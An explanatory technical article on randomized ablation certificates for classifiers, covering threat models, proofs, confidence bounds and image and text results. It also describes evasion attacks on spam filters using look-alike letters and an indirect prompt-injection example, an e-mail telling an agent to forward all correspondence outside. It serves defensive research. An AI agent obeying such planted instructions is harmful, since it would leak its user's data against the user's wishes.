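# Randomized ablation certificates for classifiers, and what carries over to agents that act in steps

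## What a robustness certificate is

A robustness certificate is a proof about a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It shows that no change of a specified kind and size to a particular input can alter the label the classifier gives it. Researchers began to look for such proofs because classifiers that perform well on ordinary data often fail on data that someone has altered on purpose. Randomized ablation, a technique from 2019, produces certificates by hiding most of an input at random, classifying what remains, repeating this many times and taking the majority label. Researchers first applied it to images, and later to text and the prompts of language models. It is less clear how much of the method carries over to AI agents, which read and act many times in a row, because a certificate covers one fixed input and an agent's input keeps growing.

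### A spam filter under attack

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, sent spam text messages to phones running three commercial filtering apps, first as written and then with small edits. The best app, Mezo, caught 89.6% of the original messages. When the researchers replaced words common in spam with words of similar meaning, leaving links and phone numbers unchanged, it caught 72.5%. A few changed words therefore switched the app's label from "spam" to "not spam" for at least 17 in every 100 messages. An altered input that is close to the original but wrongly labelled is called an adversarial example.

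Salman and colleagues also trained their own spam filter using BERT, a language model popular for classification. It caught 99.0% of the unaltered spam and between 94% and 97% after each of six visible edits, such as inserted spaces, swapped letters and substituted words. The filter would have looked robust if the researchers had tested only those edits, but it caught just 41.3% when they replaced Latin letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "a". The altered letters survive delivery to real phones, and a recipient would see nothing unusual.

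One remedy is adversarial training, which adds altered messages to the training data. The researchers retrained the BERT filter on two attacks, inserted letters and invisible characters, and tested it on others. Against five visible edits missing from its training, it came within 2.3 percentage points of a filter trained on every attack. Against look-alike letters it reached 79.7%, compared with 99.5% for the filter trained on every attack. Training on known attacks therefore helped more against similar attacks than against one that works by a different mechanism. A smaller study, *Evasion Attacks* (2026), describes a spam filter whose classifications mostly stayed the same after mild substitutions, changed spacing and an added harmless phrase, but cautions against inferring broad robustness from this.

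### Why surviving known attacks proves little

Research on image classifiers has a longer record of the same disappointment. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, sometimes without their designers intending it, so attack programs failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Once Athalye and colleagues had reconstructed a usable gradient, they defeated six of the defences completely and one partially. They point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

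Better testing reduced the problem without removing it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes resistance to ready-made attacks as "necessary but not sufficient" and calls for attacks designed against the particular defence, known as adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had already gone through adaptive tests, and circumvented every one. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so a fixed set of attacks could not have exposed them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a standard suite of attacks succeeded against a defended image classifier at most 52% of the time, while a tailored attack succeeded more than 85% of the time.

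A robustness certificate puts a lower limit on how robust a classifier is. Attacks can't provide this limit, because a successful attack gives only an upper limit, and after one attack fails, another may still succeed.

### Threat models and distances

A proof that covers every possible attack needs a definition of "possible". The threat model provides it: for each input x, it specifies the set S(x) of altered inputs that the attacker may produce. *SAFER* (2020), a work on certified text classification, gives a clear example. The attacker may replace at most R words of a sentence, each with a synonym from a fixed table:

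S(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ R, and each word x′ᵢ is a listed synonym of xᵢ }

This definition does not depend on the attacker's skill. A proof that holds for every member of S(x) holds even against an attacker who knows the whole model. The proof does not cover inputs outside S(x). If S(x) is built from a synonym table, for example, it excludes words spelled with look-alike letters unless the table lists those spellings.

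The L0 distance ‖x′ − x‖₀ is the number of positions at which two inputs of equal length, x and x′, differ. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. The two distances can differ greatly, as variations on the five-word sentence "claim your free prize today" show.

| Altered sentence | L0 distance in words | Edit distance in words |
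|---|---|---|
| claim your cash prize today | 1 | 1 |
| claim your cash prize now | 2 | 2 |
| please claim your free prize | 5 | 2 |
| please claim your free prize today | undefined (six words) | 1 |

In the third row, the attacker adds one word at the front and drops one at the end. Every remaining word shifts by one place, so all five positions differ. L0 distance suits images, whose pixels stay in place, and text when attackers can only substitute words. If they can also insert and delete words, edit distance is suitable.

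The distance also depends on the unit. Splitting "free" into "fr ee" is one insertion if the unit is a character, but a substitution plus an insertion if the unit is a word. Neither distance measures how noticeable a change is. An attacker who puts a look-alike letter into each of the five words has changed all five, even though the sentence looks the same on the screen. A threat model that lets the attacker replace two words with anything covers look-alike letters in two words, even if the defender didn't know about that attack.

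### Stability and correctness

Given a classifier g and a threat model S, a certificate for the input x proves that g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ in S(x). When the threat model limits distance, the certified radius is the largest number of changed elements that the certificate covers. If a message has a certified radius of 2 under L0 distance in words, replacing one or two words cannot change the verdict, but replacing three might. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, define the ideal quantity as the smallest perturbation size at which an adversarial example exists. Practical methods compute a lower bound on this size, so a small certified radius does not prove that an attack exists just beyond that radius.

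A certificate guarantees that the label is stable, but not that it is correct. For example, a filter that calls every message harmless has an unlimited certified radius on every message. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, Rosenfeld (2020) makes this distinction for attackers who tamper with training data, writing that if a certified output is wrong, "it would have been wrong anyways". He argues that stability is valuable in itself for decisions such as loans and parole, where people want assurance that nobody has manipulated the data to force an outcome.

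Stability can work against correctness. For a classifier that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, "this film was never dull" and "this film was always dull" differ in one word but need different labels. If either sentence has a certificate of radius 1, the classifier gives both the same label, so one label is wrong. Threat models based on synonyms are meant to avoid such cases. However, *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that the usual ways of choosing synonyms do not guarantee that the true label stays the same, although human checks found that it usually does. A large certified radius is therefore desirable only where the permitted changes do not alter the correct label.

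Researchers combine the two properties in certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, give an example with five images. The classifier mislabels two of them, which count as failures at every radius, and the other three have certified radii of 1, 2 and 3. Certified accuracy is then 60% at radius 1, 40% at radius 2 and 20% at radius 3. The calculation needs the true labels, so it describes a test set. When a new message arrives, the user of a filter can learn its certified radius but still not know whether the verdict is right.

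### Certificates from a majority vote

Proving anything directly about a large neural network is difficult. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that methods which determine exactly whether a harmful change to the input exists had not scaled beyond networks of moderate size. Randomized smoothing avoids the difficulty by proving something about a different classifier, built from an ordinary model called the base classifier, f. The base classifier labels many randomly disturbed copies of the input, and the smoothed classifier, g, returns the most common label. The certificate applies only to g, and f can remain as fragile as before.

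For images, the disturbance is Gaussian noise: a random number, drawn from a bell curve of width σ, added to every pixel value. Suppose that f gives the most frequent label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. Cohen and colleagues proved that the label of g cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of the alteration is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With two classes and σ = 0.5, a 60% vote gives a radius of about 0.13, a 90% vote about 0.64, and a 99% vote about 1.16.

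The proof for two classes is a worst-case argument. An alteration δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all base classifiers that give the winning label to a share p₁ of the original cloud, the one that gives it to the smallest share of the shifted cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the winning share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p₁). With p₂ = 1 − p₁, the formula above reduces to this bound.

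The argument assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to networks of any size. No radius larger than R can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, because beyond R there is always some base classifier with the same vote shares for which the label changes. A particular network may well be more robust than its certificate shows. In practice, p₁ can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses a confidence bound on p₁ from a finite sample and holds with high probability.

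On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. These radii are small. An alteration of size 1.0 could change a single pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. Robustness also reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The classifier with the best result at radius 0.5 labelled 67% of them correctly, and the one with the best result at radius 3.0, which used four times as much noise, labelled 44% correctly.

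None of this transfers directly to words. Adding 0.3 to a brightness value gives another brightness value, but no word is "prize" plus 0.3. Computers store words as numbers, but the numbering is arbitrary, so the next number may stand for an unrelated word. Insertions are harder to handle because they change the sentence's length, so the original and altered sentences can't be subtracted position by position. One could add noise to the vectors a language model uses to represent words, but the certificate would then cover only changes up to a certain distance between vectors, and replacing a single word can change the vectors by a large distance.

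Hiding words is a disturbance that makes sense for text. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) reports a classifier that stayed above 90% accuracy with 40% of the words masked. The same masking restored the correct label on half of the adversarial examples. These experiments suggest that a base classifier can tolerate losing many words, but they prove nothing about other attacks. For images, Levine and Feizi had already proved that hiding limits how much an attacker can change the vote, since a hidden alteration has no effect.

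### From one input to an agent

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a file system. The model reads the user's instruction and chooses an action. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, which the model reads before choosing its next action. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of instructions, observations, tool results and actions. Each action depends on the trajectory so far and affects what comes next.

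Prompt injection is an attack that puts text into a model's input to make the model depart from what its operator or user wants. Delattre and Cao apply the term to strings that an attacker appends to a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a user asks an agent to add up the unpaid invoices in a mailbox, and one of the e-mails contains an instruction to forward all the correspondence to an outside address. The attacker has altered only one e-mail, but if the agent obeys, its next action changes, then the tool result that follows, and the rest of the run may have little in common with a run without the attack. Counting the differences between the two runs would therefore greatly overstate what the attacker did. Delattre and Cao observe that such attacks target behaviour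 rather than labels and need not be limited in size, and conclude that robustness for these systems has to be defined over the flow of interaction as well as over prompts.

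## Randomized ablation as introduced in 2019

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so a classifier can recognise many images from a small fraction of their pixels. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) used this redundancy as a defence by training and testing networks on images with pixel values removed at random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network that saw only 10% of the values labelled 81.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 93.9% for a network of the same design that saw complete images. On traffic signs, accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points. When the researchers attacked the networks by altering up to 3% of the pixels, the networks that saw fewer values resisted better. However, the researchers did not prove that the networks would resist other attacks.

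Levine and Feizi gave a proof later that year. In it, they count how many of the possible choices of hidden pixels include every altered pixel.

### The construction

Let x be an input with d elements. For an image these are the pixels, and a colour pixel counts as one element however many of its colour channels the attacker changes. The defender chooses a number k, much smaller than d, and proceeds as follows:

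1. Draw k of the d positions at random, so that every set of k positions is equally likely.
2. Keep the elements at those positions and replace all the others by NULL, a symbol that means "no information here".
3. Give the result to the base classifier f and record its label.
4. Repeat with new draws and return the label that f gives most often.

For example, if the input is a row of five black-and-white pixels, [0, 1, 1, 0, 1], and the draw selects positions 2, 4 and 5, the base classifier receives [NULL, 1, NULL, 0, 1]. NULL differs from 0 because 0 gives the pixel's colour (black).

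Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that f returns class i on a random ablation of x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the largest pᵢ(x). There are C(d, k) = d!/(k!(d−k)!) possible ablations, the number of ways to choose k things from d, and pᵢ(x) is the share of them that f labels i. A computer could go through them all for a short input, but a handwritten digit of 784 pixels with k = 45 has more than 10⁷³, so in practice the defender estimates the shares from a random sample. The proof is easier to follow if we first treat the shares as known exactly.

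### How far an attacker can move the vote

Levine and Feizi's theorem concerns two inputs, x and x′, that differ in at most ρ elements. For every class i,

|pᵢ(x′) − pᵢ(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k)

The hit probability Δ is the chance that at least one of ρ changed elements is among the k visible ones. With a single changed element, Δ equals the retention rate q = k/d.

To prove the theorem, let D be the set of positions at which x and x′ differ, and let T be the random set of visible positions. Either T misses D entirely or T hits it, so each class probability splits into two parts:

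pᵢ(x) = Pr(f labels the ablation of x as i, and T misses D) + Pr(f labels the ablation of x as i, and T hits D)

The same split applies to pᵢ(x′). If T misses D, then x and x′ agree at every visible position and have NULL everywhere else. The two ablated inputs are then identical, and f gives them the same label. The "miss" parts of pᵢ(x) and pᵢ(x′) are therefore equal, and they cancel when one probability is subtracted from the other:

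pᵢ(x′) − pᵢ(x) = Pr(f labels the ablation of x′ as i, and T hits D) − Pr(f labels the ablation of x as i, and T hits D)

Both terms on the right lie between 0 and Pr(T hits D), so they differ by at most Pr(T hits D). Of the C(d, k) equally likely choices of T, C(d−|D|, k) avoid the |D| changed positions, so Pr(T hits D) = 1 − C(d−|D|, k)/C(d, k). This probability grows with |D|, and |D| is at most ρ, so the probability is at most Δ.

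As with Gaussian noise, the argument doesn't depend on how f works internally. It also places no limit on how much the attacker can change each element. But the attacker must choose x′ before the defender randomly draws the positions that will be visible.

### From vote shares to a certificate

Let A be the class with the most votes on x. Either of two conditions guarantees that A also wins on every x′ within distance ρ.

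The majority condition is p_A(x) > 1/2 + Δ. By the theorem, an attack lowers the share of A by at most Δ, so p_A(x′) is still above one half and no other class can match it.

The gap condition requires p_A(x) − p_B(x) > 2Δ, where B is the runner-up to A. In the worst case, the attack moves a share Δ of the votes from A to a single rival. A's share is then at least p_A(x) − Δ and no rival's share is more than p_B(x) + Δ, so under the condition A still has the largest share.

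With two classes, the majority and gap conditions are the same, because p_B = 1 − p_A. With more classes, any input that meets the majority condition also meets the gap condition, but the reverse is not always true. Levine and Feizi nevertheless used the majority condition in their experiments. It requires an estimate for only one class. The gap condition requires estimates that hold for all classes at once, and these are less precise when there are many classes.

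The arithmetic is the same for any kind of element, so consider a message of 20 words of which 4 stay visible, and an attacker who may replace 2 words. There are C(20, 4) = 4,845 ablations. Of these, C(18, 4) = 3,060 show neither replaced word and the other 1,785 show at least one. So Δ = 1,785/4,845, or about 0.368, and under the majority condition the top class needs more than 0.868 of the votes, which is at least 4,208. If a class with 4,208 votes lost all 1,785 votes from ablations that show a replaced word, it would still have 2,423, and the other classes together would have 2,422.

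Suppose instead that a filter sorts messages into five categories, and one category receives 80% of the votes while the other four receive 5% each. With two replaced words, the majority condition fails because 0.80 is below 0.868. But the gap of 0.75 exceeds 2Δ, which is about 0.737, so the gap condition holds and the label is safe. Even if every exposed vote went to one rival, the top category would still lead by about 43% to 42%.

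The example with two classes also shows why counting alone cannot give a better result. If the top class had 4,207 votes instead of 4,208, a base classifier could cast all 1,785 exposed votes for that class on the original message and against it on the altered one. The class would then lose by 2,422 votes to 2,423. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* that this limit holds in general. Apart from a small rounding gain, the gap condition gives the largest radius that anyone can guarantee without assumptions about the base classifier.

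### The ceiling on the radius

With 4 of 20 words visible, three replaced words raise Δ to about 0.509. The majority condition would then require more than 100% of the votes, so no message can have a certified radius of 3, however good the base classifier is. Levine and Feizi plot how Δ grows with k and ρ but do not state the general limit on the certified radius, which follows from their theorem in a few lines.

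Suppose that every ablation receives the same label, so that p_A = 1 and p_B = 0. Both conditions then reduce to Δ < 1/2, which means that more than half of the ablations must miss every changed element. Consider the changed elements one at a time. The first is hidden with probability 1 − k/d. Given that, the second is hidden with probability 1 − k/(d−1), because the k visible positions now lie among the remaining d−1. Continuing in this way,

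1 − Δ = (1 − k/d) · (1 − k/(d−1)) · … · (1 − k/(d−ρ+1))

The first factor equals 1 − q, and each later factor is slightly smaller. The product is therefore at most (1−q)^ρ, and a certificate of radius ρ is possible only if

(1−q)^ρ > 1/2

When the changed elements are a small part of a long input, the product is very close to (1−q)^ρ. The two are equal in the variant that keeps each element independently with probability q.

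| Share of the input kept (q) | Largest radius that (1−q)^ρ > 1/2 permits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 5% | 13 |
| 2% | 34 |
| 1% | 68 |

If half the input is kept, the method cannot certify robustness to even one changed element, because that element is visible in half of the ablations and can change half of the votes. When the fraction kept, q, is small, the largest radius that can be certified is about 0.69/q, so doubling the radius requires halving the fraction of the input given to the base classifier. To cover 30 changed elements, q must be below 1 − 2^(−1/30), or about 2.3%, so at most 22 words of a 1,000-word document could stay visible.

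Better training cannot raise this limit, though it can bring the votes closer to unanimity. The method therefore suits inputs that contain redundant evidence for their label. If the correct label depends on one word, most ablations hide that word, so it has little effect on the vote.

### Showing a network that a pixel is missing

The certificates are useful only if f labels heavily ablated inputs correctly and consistently, but training on complete images includes no examples with 94% of the pixels missing. Levine and Feizi therefore trained f on ablated images, with the same k that they used after training. To save computing time, they hid the same positions in every image of a training batch.

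The researchers also had to express NULL in numbers. A greyscale pixel is a single number s between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so every value already stands for some shade. They gave the network two numbers per pixel, s and 1−s, and encoded NULL as (0, 0). Black becomes (0, 1), white (1, 0) and mid-grey (0.5, 0.5). The two numbers add up to one for every real shade and to zero for a missing pixel, so the network can distinguish a missing pixel from any shade, without the encoding biasing it towards a particular one. Colour images need six numbers per pixel instead of three. The only other change to a standard network is a first layer that accepts the extra numbers.

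The networks memorised their training images despite being trained on random ablations. On CIFAR-10 with 75 visible pixels, the base classifier correctly labelled 99.3% of ablated training images but only 74.1% of ablated test images. This surprised Levine and Feizi, because the network had never seen a complete image and was unlikely to see the same ablation twice. A larger network correctly labelled 75.2% of the ablated test images, but they judged the gain too small to justify running the larger network 10,000 times for every image.

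### Results on images

Levine and Feizi summarised each experiment by its median certified radius, the largest radius at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. They certified each image at 95% confidence, using 10,000 ablated copies. The table gives some of their results for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The last column gives the largest radius that unanimous votes could certify, which was calculated from the formula for Δ and is not in their paper.

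| Pixels kept | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Median certified radius | Ceiling with unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none | 101 |
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 52 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 17 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

Showing the base classifier more pixels makes its votes more nearly unanimous but lowers the ceiling, while with very few pixels it errs too often to come near the ceiling. The best median, 8 pixels, occurs at the intermediate values k = 40 and k = 45, and the researchers preferred 45 for its higher accuracy. At that setting Δ is about 0.378 for eight changed pixels, so at least half of the test digits received the correct label with roughly 88% of the votes or more.

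Ablation reduced accuracy more on photographs. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels, the best median was 7 pixels, with an accuracy of 78.3% at k = 75. The same network without ablation reached 93.0%. Increasing k to 150 raised accuracy to 85.2% but lowered the median to 4. Levine and Feizi suggest that each pixel matters more in these pictures, which are visually complex but have low resolution.

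ImageNet photographs have 50,176 pixels. With k = 1,000 of them visible, about 2%, the smoothed classifier labelled 61.0% of a sample of 400 images correctly, against 76.2% for an ordinary network, and the median certified radius was 16 pixels. The many misclassified images pull that median down. Among the images with a certificate for the correct class, the median was 63 pixels at k = 500, 33 at k = 1,000 and 16 at k = 2,000. The largest possible radii at these settings work out to 69, 34 and 17. For at least half of those images, the votes were so close to unanimous that a better base classifier could have added only a few pixels to the radius.

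### Why hiding beat random replacement

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) also certifies robustness in L0 distance, but its method keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a different random value. On MNIST images reduced to pure black and white, its certified accuracy was 52.4% at radius 4 and 35.7% at radius 5, so its median certified radius was 4, compared with 8 for Levine and Feizi. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 53.8% at radius 1 and 39.4% at radius 2, giving a median of 1, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi. The ImageNet gap is wider than these medians indicate, because Lee and colleagues counted each colour channel separately. Their median certificate covers a change to one channel of one pixel, whereas the median certificate from ablation covers changes to all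 the channels of 16 pixels.

The two teams had used different sample sizes and confidence levels, so Levine and Feizi repeated their certification on both datasets with Lee and colleagues' settings of 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence. The medians stayed the same.

They attribute the difference to the information each disturbed copy gives the base classifier. An ablated copy shows which pixels are genuine and which are missing. After random replacement, the classifier receives a complete image in which most values are false and nothing marks the genuine ones. For example, in a black-and-white digit, a pixel the defender has flipped looks exactly like an original pixel.

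Levine and Feizi quantify this with mutual information, which measures how many bits of information about the original image a disturbed copy provides on average. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values of 8 bits each. If replacement keeps 10% of them, a certificate for one changed value requires the base classifier to be right on 59.6% of the copies. To certify one changed value at the same accuracy, ablation can keep at most 14,521 values, or 9.6%. Each kept value provides its full 8 bits, for a total of 116,168 bits. The replacement copy provides about 50,590 bits, less than half as many, although it keeps slightly more of the original values. The calculation assumes that all images are equally likely, which is far from true of real photographs, so the ratio only illustrates the mechanism.

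A test of the NULL symbol supports the same explanation. Levine and Feizi replaced their two-number encoding with the average shade of the training images, as Hosseini and colleagues had done. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median radius from 8 to 7. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.7% and the median radius stayed at 7. The average shade on MNIST is dark grey and most pixels are black or white, so the network could still detect which pixels were ablated. Ablation evidently does not need a special symbol if the base classifier can recognise the ablated pixels. The certificate is valid with either encoding, because the original and altered images still become identical when every changed pixel is ablated.

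The ablation certificate is also easier to compute because it needs only the vote shares and the formula for Δ. Lee and colleagues had to group all possible disturbed images by how much more likely each was to come from the original image than from the altered one. For ImageNet-sized images, this took about four days per combination of radius and retention probability, although the results could then be reused for every image and model.

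### Certified radius and actual attacks

Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with the Pointwise attack, which needs only a classifier's outputs. They counted an abstention, in which the sampled votes do not settle the majority, as a success for the attacker. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an unprotected network and 22 for the best earlier defence in the comparison. The ablation classifier was somewhat less accurate on unaltered digits, labelling 96.7% correctly, compared with 99.0% for that earlier defence and 99.1% for the unprotected network.

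The certified 8 pixels hold against every attack, whereas this particular attack needed to change 31 pixels on 275 test images. Levine and Feizi chose an attack that does not follow gradients because a vote count has no gradients. An attack designed around the vote might succeed with fewer pixels.

Part of the gap comes from the method itself. At k = 45, no certificate can exceed 11 pixels, so even a perfect base classifier could not have been certified at 31. The proof must cover a base classifier that changes its vote whenever it sees even one altered pixel, and real networks are rarely so fragile. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of this worst-case assumption for their own method by trying every possible change of one or two pixels on MNIST. At radius 1, the smoothed classifier was robust and correct on 95.4% of the digits, and the certificates covered 92.1%. At radius 2, the figures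 were 92.6% and 77.4%.

Other approaches have since produced larger certificates on MNIST. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) reports a median certificate of 13 pixels for a classifier that compares an image with boxes learned from the training data and takes no vote. Pal, Vidal and Sulam found this classifier hard to train on more complicated images, whereas ablation works with any base classifier that can label an input from a small part of it.

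## From exact probabilities to finite samples

The ablation certificate depends on the top class's exact share of the votes, which a defender can compute only for very short inputs. In *CERT-ED*, which certifies text classifiers by deleting random words, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) note that the computation needed for an exact result grows exponentially with the length of the text. Defenders therefore classify a random sample of ablations and work out how low the true share could plausibly be.

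Sampling introduces an error that the hit-probability theorem doesn't have, because the sample may by chance contain too many ablations that favour the top class. The defender chooses a limit α, usually 0.001, on the probability of a false certificate. The certificate then holds with probability at least 1 − α.

### Choosing a label and bounding its share

Levine and Feizi took over the sampling procedure that Cohen and colleagues had designed for Gaussian noise. For ablation it works as follows:

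1. Classify n₀ random ablations of the input. The most frequent label becomes the candidate.
2. Classify n new random ablations and count the votes, v, for the candidate.
3. From v and n, compute a lower bound L that exceeds the candidate's true share with probability at most α.
4. If L is at most 1/2, abstain. Otherwise, return the candidate together with the largest radius ρ for which L > 1/2 + Δ.

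Cohen and colleagues used n₀ = 100 and n = 100,000. The first sample can be small because a wrong guess rarely leads to a false certificate. If the candidate is not the majority label, its true share is at most one half, so L exceeds one half with probability at most α. Otherwise, the procedure abstains.

The certificate relies on L being no higher than the candidate's true share, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. If L also exceeds 1/2 + Δ, then so does the true share. This majority condition guarantees the label.

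### The Clopper–Pearson bound

If the n votes are independent and each goes to the candidate with the same unknown probability p, then v follows a binomial distribution. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the lowest value of p at which a count as high as v would not be too surprising:

L = inf{ p : Pr(Bin(n, p) ≥ v) > α }

Here Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p. Software usually computes L as a quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters v and n − v + 1. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) gives L in this form. For example, 97 votes out of 100 give L ≈ 0.876 at α = 0.001, compared with the observed 97%.

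When all n votes agree, Pr(Bin(n, p) ≥ n) is simply pⁿ, and the bound becomes

L = α^(1/n)

Ten unanimous votes give a bound of only 0.501, because a label whose true share is one half would win all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. The table shows how the bound improves with more votes. The radii come from this formula, for ablation that keeps each element independently and for Gaussian noise of width σ.

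| Unanimous votes | Bound L at α = 0.001 | Radius with 5% kept | Radius with 1% kept | Radius with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0 | 0 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 11 | 56 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 13 | 67 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 13 | 68 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 13 | 68 | 3.81σ |

The Gaussian radius keeps growing as L approaches 1, so more votes always help. The ablation radius cannot exceed 13 or 68 elements, and 1,000 unanimous votes bring it within one element of that limit. This helps explain why Levine and Feizi's median radii did not change when the number of samples increased from 10,000 to 100,000.

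For the 20-word message with 4 words visible and two replaced, Δ is 0.368 and L must exceed 0.868. Solving 0.001^(1/n) > 0.868 gives n ≥ 49, so certifying this message at α = 0.001 requires at least 49 votes. At α = 0.05 the minimum is 22, so the much stricter confidence level requires little more than twice as many votes.

A sample of exactly 49 votes is a poor choice because a single dissenting vote prevents the certificate. If the candidate label's true share is 95%, all 49 votes agree in only about 8% of attempts. With 100 votes, the label needs at least 97, which it gets in about 26% of attempts. With 1,000 votes, it needs only about 90%, which it practically always gets. Large samples therefore help mainly on inputs where the base classifier is largely, but not completely, consistent.

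Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that the Clopper–Pearson bound is also slightly looser than necessary. A sample of n votes has only n + 1 possible counts, so the bound can take only n + 1 values, and for most true shares its error rate is below α. For a share above α^(1/n), the error rate is zero. Voráček draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and uses it to interpolate between neighbouring bounds. The resulting bound has an error rate of exactly α, and he proves that no other valid bound is tighter. When the votes are unanimous, the new bound is (α/W)^(1/n) whenever W exceeds α, so 49 votes with W = 0.5 would give 0.881 instead of 0.869. The defender must draw W only once, since redrawing until the result is favourable would invalidate the guarantee. With thousands of votes, the gain is negligible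 for ablation because the radius is already close to its ceiling.

### Independent votes

The binomial formula assumes that the votes are independent. *Position* (2025), a critique of treating certificates as proof of security, makes this assumption explicit by defining the estimate as an average over independent copies drawn from the same distribution. If a programming error makes a filter draw ten masks (sets of visible positions) and use each one ten times, only ten of its 100 votes are independent. When all 100 agree, the formula gives a bound of 0.933, but ten independent votes support a bound of only 0.501. Repeated masks are harmless only in training, because training doesn't affect the validity of the certificate.

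The base classifier may itself be random, like a language model that samples its answers. Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for both deterministic and random functions. The ablation proof still works too, because when a mask hides every changed element, the base classifier receives the same input and gives each label with the same probability. But its randomness must be independent from one call to the next. If a model's answer of "spam" or "harmless" depends only on a random seed, and the server sets that seed once for the whole sample, a thousand votes will all agree even though the true share of each label is 50%. A cache that returns stored answers can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Apart from this randomness, each answer must depend only on the ablated input in that call. Otherwise, an altered word could affect votes even when the mask hides it.

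### Masks that an attacker can foresee

The confidence bound applies to masks drawn at random after the input is fixed. Suppose a filter always uses the same 49 masks, each of which leaves 10 words of a 1,000-word document visible. If an attacker replaces 25 words, a fresh mask shows at least one of them with probability 0.225. Forty-nine unanimous votes give a lower bound of L ≈ 0.869 on the winning class's true share, which is above the required 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725, so the certificate would cover all changes to 25 words. However, an attacker who knows the masks can replace one visible word from each of 25 masks and influence 25 of the 49 votes, a majority. The theorem about the true shares still holds, but the 49 votes are no longer a random sample from which to estimate them.

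Random number generators are a less obvious source of this problem. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a deterministic calculation from a starting value, the seed. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that an attacker who tampers with this calculation can inflate the certified radius. They modified the default generator of NumPy, a widely used Python library, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. One attack changed at most one bit of each 64-bit number, the one that sets the sign of the noise. In its strongest form, it overstated the certified radius by more than half for 28% of the images on which the manipulated and unmanipulated classifiers agreed. For one image the reported radius was 81 times too large.

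A weaker version, which changed fewer numbers, overstated the radius by more than half for 9% of these images and was harder to detect. The US standards institute NIST publishes 15 tests for random number generators, three of which reliably detected the attack on sequences of a million bits. The manipulated generator's pass rate on these three tests fell substantially only above 100,000 bits, whereas NIST's recommended minimum for them is 100 bits.

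These figures apply to Gaussian noise, which software generates by transforming uniform random numbers. Ablation doesn't use Gaussian noise, but a manipulated generator could still make chosen positions visible too often. If a position is visible in 30% of the ablations instead of the intended 5%, an attacker who replaces that element can change 30% of the votes, and the formula for Δ no longer holds. Dahiya and colleagues observe that machine learning needs random numbers with an accurate distribution, while cryptographers care mainly about unpredictability. Ablation used to defend against an attacker needs random numbers that are both accurately distributed and unpredictable.

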